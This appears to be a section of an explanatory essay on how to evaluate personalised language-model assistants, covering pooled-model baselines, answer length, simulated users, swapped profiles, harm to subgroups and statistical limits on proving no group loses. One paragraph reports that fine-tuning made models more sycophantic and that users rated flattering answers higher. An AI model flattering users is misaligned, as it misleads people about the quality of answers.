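Summary length is the easiest case, but the best length depends on the situation as well as the person. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025) tested an assistant that adapted its answers to users' expertise while they answered timed certification questions. The adapted answers moderately improved exam performance. Detailed examples and explanations helped non-experts less under time pressure, though people preferred them in calmer settings. An assistant that follows a user's usual preferences could therefore still give them too much to read when time is short.

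A developer training an assistant to console people is unlikely to have many comparisons from bereaved people of every faith. Asking users what they want, as suggested earlier, largely avoids both poor overlap and poor routing. Gârbacea puts emotionally charged situations in a middle category, where personalisation is acceptable if users can see how it works, control it and contest it.

For medication, Gârbacea would let assistants adapt only their style, keeping safety-critical information the same whatever users say they prefer. The patient's ulcer in the warfarin example doesn't fit this rule neatly, because it isn't a preference and the right advice depends on it. A sensible reading of the rule is that patients with the same medical facts should get the same advice. The assistant could then ask every patient about ulcers before discussing ibuprofen, instead of relying on what it remembers.

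### Comparing with the best pooled model

Estimating all these quantities separately would take a lot of work. A developer can measure most of the total directly by giving real users answers from the personalised model and from the best pooled one, without telling them which is which.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries, who had all contributed to PRISM two years earlier, talk to four models. The first was a generic 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and the second was the same model after DPO on everyone's PRISM choices. The third had similar training but also learned a short vector for each participant. The fourth had a description of the participant in its prompt, and for some people it was a larger model.

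| Model | Favourite after one response | Rating compared with the generic model, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised training | 31.8% | +5.78 |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.61 |

Without the pooled model for comparison, personalisation would have appeared to add nearly six points. Pooled training achieved three-quarters of that gain, and personalisation added the remaining 1.46 points. This difference was statistically significant in the ratings, but not in which model people ranked first after a full conversation.

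Answer length explains part of the pattern. The two fine-tuned models wrote longer answers, and each extra 100 characters in the first response raised by 57% the odds that a participant chose it. Adjusting for length reduced the pooled model's advantage over the generic model more than it reduced the personalised model's. Individual training may therefore matter more than the raw ratings suggest, though not very much in this experiment. Putting the description in the prompt did poorly largely because it produced shorter answers.

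Part of the robustness loss can also appear as a benefit in ratings. Both kinds of fine-tuning made the model more sycophantic, by half a point on a ten-point scale, and participants rated more sycophantic answers higher. Tolety, Mika and colleagues warn in *Personalization Methods Should Address Sycophancy Risks to Improve LLM Alignment* that optimising systems for satisfaction can reward flattery as if it were useful adaptation. This is another reason to have independent raters check the facts.

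Independent raters are less useful for judging taste. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), evaluators who knew nothing about the user preferred the answer written without a profile in 62.5% of comparisons. When they saw the user's true profile, this fell to 54.8%, still a slight majority. Showing them a scrambled profile instead removed 57% of the shift, so most of it came from the match between the answer and the user.

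Simulated users are a poor substitute for real ones when the difference is this small. Zhang, Liu and August (2026) note in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* that most evaluations of personalisation have relied on synthetic data. In PRISM-X, the researchers also had GPT-4o play each participant and rank the transcripts of that person's conversations. It picked the participant's favourite model 40.1% of the time, whereas participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 68.8% of the time. The simulated users also ranked the pooled model above the personalised one, which would have reversed the decision.

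Both models have to be tested at the same time, because people's opinions of an assistant change as they use it. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 992 people to five days of relationship advice from a model with memories of earlier sessions, a model with a profile from a survey, or one with no personal information. As the days passed, participants rated all three as more useful and competent and felt closer to them. Personalisation made no significant difference to any of these ratings, although participants noticed it and rated both personalised models as much more tailored to them. A company that introduced memory and surveyed its customers before and afterwards could easily credit the memory with an improvement that came from familiarity.

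### New users and swapped profiles

PRISM-X tested new conversations with people whose choices were already in the training data. Its personalised model uses a generic vector for new users, so the 1.46 points don't measure how well the system would learn a new user's tastes. A developer can measure this by leaving some people out of training entirely, giving the system as many of each person's choices as a new user would normally make, and then testing it on that person's later prompts. The test should include kinds of prompt that the system has seen little of. PRISM-X tested conversations about emotional wellbeing, which were absent from the training data, and found no sign that the fine-tuned models' advantage was smaller there.

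The swap test described earlier, in which users get answers based on someone else's profile, also gives an estimate of w. *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (2026) compared text generated with the user's own learned representation, another user's, and the average of all users' representations. With one example per user, word overlap with what the user had written (ROUGE-1) was 0.42 with the right representation and 0.34 with another user's. On most such measures, the right representation scored highest, the average second and the wrong one lowest, the same order as r, c and w in the formula.

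However, swapping in a random user's history changes the subject matter as well as the person. If a gardener's history replaces a doctor's, the assistant loses medical examples relevant to a question about drug interactions, along with information about the doctor's tastes. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (2026) therefore uses replacements that are increasingly similar to the user's own history, first from a similar real user and then assembled from several other people's items. If a similar doctor's history works just as well, the developer has a reason to adapt to doctors, but not to store a separate profile of each one.

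*Less Is Personal* (2026) makes a finer comparison by replacing a record in the user's profile with one of similar content from somebody else. Human judges, who didn't know which profile had produced each text, answered separate questions about whether the text did the task, whether it matched the user's style, and which text they preferred overall. Separate questions matter because a profile may improve the text just by containing good examples of the task.

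### Whether every group gains

An average gain can include large losses for some people. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025) tested whether a model's decisions about apps' access to data matched users' own decisions. With one model, personalisation raised agreement by an average of 4.02 points per user, but individual changes ranged from a gain of 54.55 points to a loss of 33.33. Some of this spread is probably due to chance, which is less of a problem for groups because they are larger.

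Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, propose two tests for every group. Its members should do at least as well with the personalised model as with a generic one, and at least as well with their own group's version as with any other group's. The second is a swapped-profile test applied to groups. In one of their examples, a model screens patients for sleep apnoea, and adding age and sex reduces its overall error rate on the training data from 20.4% to 19.4%:

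| Group | Generic error | Personalised error |
|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 38.1% | 26.8% |
| Men under 30 | 23.9% | 26.7% |
| Women aged 30 to 60 | 30.3% | 29.1% |
| Men aged 30 to 60 | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| Women over 60 | 19.3% | 21.9% |
| Men over 60 | 11.0% | 8.2% |

Young men and older women would have been better off if the model had ignored their age and sex. These groups have only 49 and 123 members, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the same kind of harm appeared on test data.

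In the paper's example, a disease affects young men and older women but not young women or older men. A model that makes one adjustment for being young and another for being female may learn that both raise the risk. It will then be right about the two affected groups but wrong about every young woman. Total errors fall from 50 with the generic model to 24, but all 24 are young women whom the generic model had classified correctly. An assistant could make the same mistake if it learned separately that experts like detail and that busy people like bullet points, then gave busy experts a long list.

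Suriyakumar and colleagues added group attributes to models in a standard way and found statistically significant harm to at least one group on at least four of six clinical datasets. No method of personalisation avoided this harm on every dataset. Their simplest remedy, similar to the fallback in the worked example, is to use the generic model's predictions for any group that does better with them. They could measure harm by error rates because these prediction tasks had known correct answers. An assistant's developer would have to use users' judgements of the responses they received instead.

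Showing that no group loses can take an enormous amount of data. Monteiro Paes, Long and colleagues (2022), in *On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction*, consider a test that must distinguish a model that improves accuracy for every group by at least ε from one that makes some group worse off. The test can approve a harmful model or reject a good one. With G equally large groups and m people in each, there are cases in which, for any test,

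the two error rates added together ≥ 1 − (1 + 4ε²)^(m/2) / √G

Values of the bound above 50% make sense only as a total of the two rates, although the paper presents the bound as their average. Tossing a coin gives an average of 50% and a total of 100%.

Suppose the developer wants to verify a gain of one percentage point and has data on 8 billion people, roughly everyone alive. The total error is at least 13% with 18 yes-or-no attributes and at least 97% with 19, because each added attribute doubles the number of groups and halves the number of people in each. A profile in an assistant's memory could easily contain more than 19 such attributes. With data on 50,000 people, the limit is three attributes, or eight groups.

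These are worst cases, and real data may be easier to test. Larger gains are also much easier to verify. Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025), in *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, tighten the bound and extend it to continuous scores. If individual gains are normally distributed with a standard deviation of σ, keeping the average of the two error rates to 25% requires at least

m = (σ² / ε²) · ln(1 + G)

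people per group. Suppose σ is 2 on the scale of the worked example and the developer wants to verify its final gain of 0.26. Two groups need at least 65 people each, and 32 groups need 207 each, or about 6,600 in total. For a gain of 0.05, the 32 groups would need about 179,000 people. The developer should therefore choose a few groups in advance, based on who seems most likely to lose, instead of testing every combination of attributes.

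Cornelis and colleagues got an inconclusive result when they trained models, with and without age and race as inputs, to predict whether hospital patients would stay longer than three days. Personalisation improved accuracy by 0.26 points overall but reduced it by 2.16 points for non-white patients aged 18 to 45. With 13,337 patients in the test data, any test for a gain of 0.2 points in every group could have an average error rate above 40%. They suggest that a practitioner would probably keep the generic model, which seems right when the average gain is tiny. But if the average gain were large, waiting for proof that every small group benefits would also harm people, including members of those groups.

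### The dispute over personalised models

Gârbacea's 2026 position paper argues that personalisation can improve answers for people with minority tastes without making them worse for the majority. In the formula's terms, she thinks c is low for many users, r is much higher, and developers can keep k small by keeping the facts and safety rules the same for everyone. She also responds to the arguments for a common default, which are that aggregated models already satisfy most users, preferences are unstable, shared behaviour makes a company easier to hold to account, and detailed profiles make manipulation easier. Someone who accepts these arguments thinks c is already close to r, p will be low, and k is large or impossible to measure.

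Gârbacea replies, on the value of the common response, that satisfied users don't know what they are missing. PRISM-X let people make that comparison, and on average they were missing little, with a gap of 1.46 points. But it tested one small model with one method, and the average could hide a large benefit for a minority. Other evidence is more favourable to her. *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work* (2025) randomly assigned 331 people assistants with different degrees of personalisation, and those with a fully personalised one wrote better marketing plans than those with a generic one. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) reports improvements of varying size for people with every kind of value priority it examined. However, it compared personalised models with the base model, so pooled training might have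 produced some of the same improvement. This also applies to the 15–30% gains that Gârbacea cites from LaMP, a benchmark of personalised writing and classification, because they are measured against models without personalisation.

On unstable preferences, she answers that some tastes, such as communication style, last longer than others, such as risk tolerance. A system could learn the lasting ones and ask about the rest. This is a claim about p, and developers can test it by checking how well a user's old choices predict new ones. In PRISM-X, 92% of participants said the description of an ideal assistant they had written two years earlier still reflected their preferences. This supports her claim about general tastes, but it doesn't show that an assistant can tell which one applies to a particular prompt.

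Another position paper, *Assistive AI requires Personalized Specialists, not Generalists* (2026), argues that the most valuable assistants will be closely tied to one person and that the most important data for them appear only after deployment. Use may therefore supply the missing data, but it will increase overlap only if the assistant keeps offering alternatives. The paper itself lists self-reinforcing errors among the problems to solve. For example, an assistant that infers early on that someone likes short answers may stop offering long ones, and a year of use would then add thousands of interactions without showing whether the inference was right.

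The loss of robustness is the hardest quantity to determine. Gârbacea relies on universal safety limits, audits and user control to contain it. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* expresses less confidence in technical fixes. It says that its method could also be used for persuasion, and that no change to the method can remove this possibility because it comes with the ability to personalise.

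Part of the disagreement is about values. Someone may want everybody to get the same account of a political dispute, even if each user would rate a tailored account more highly. Counting only users' ratings of their own answers gives no weight to whether the account is shared. Gârbacea's proposal keeps the facts the same for everyone but lets the emphasis vary, so a defender of the common default could accept all her estimates and still object.
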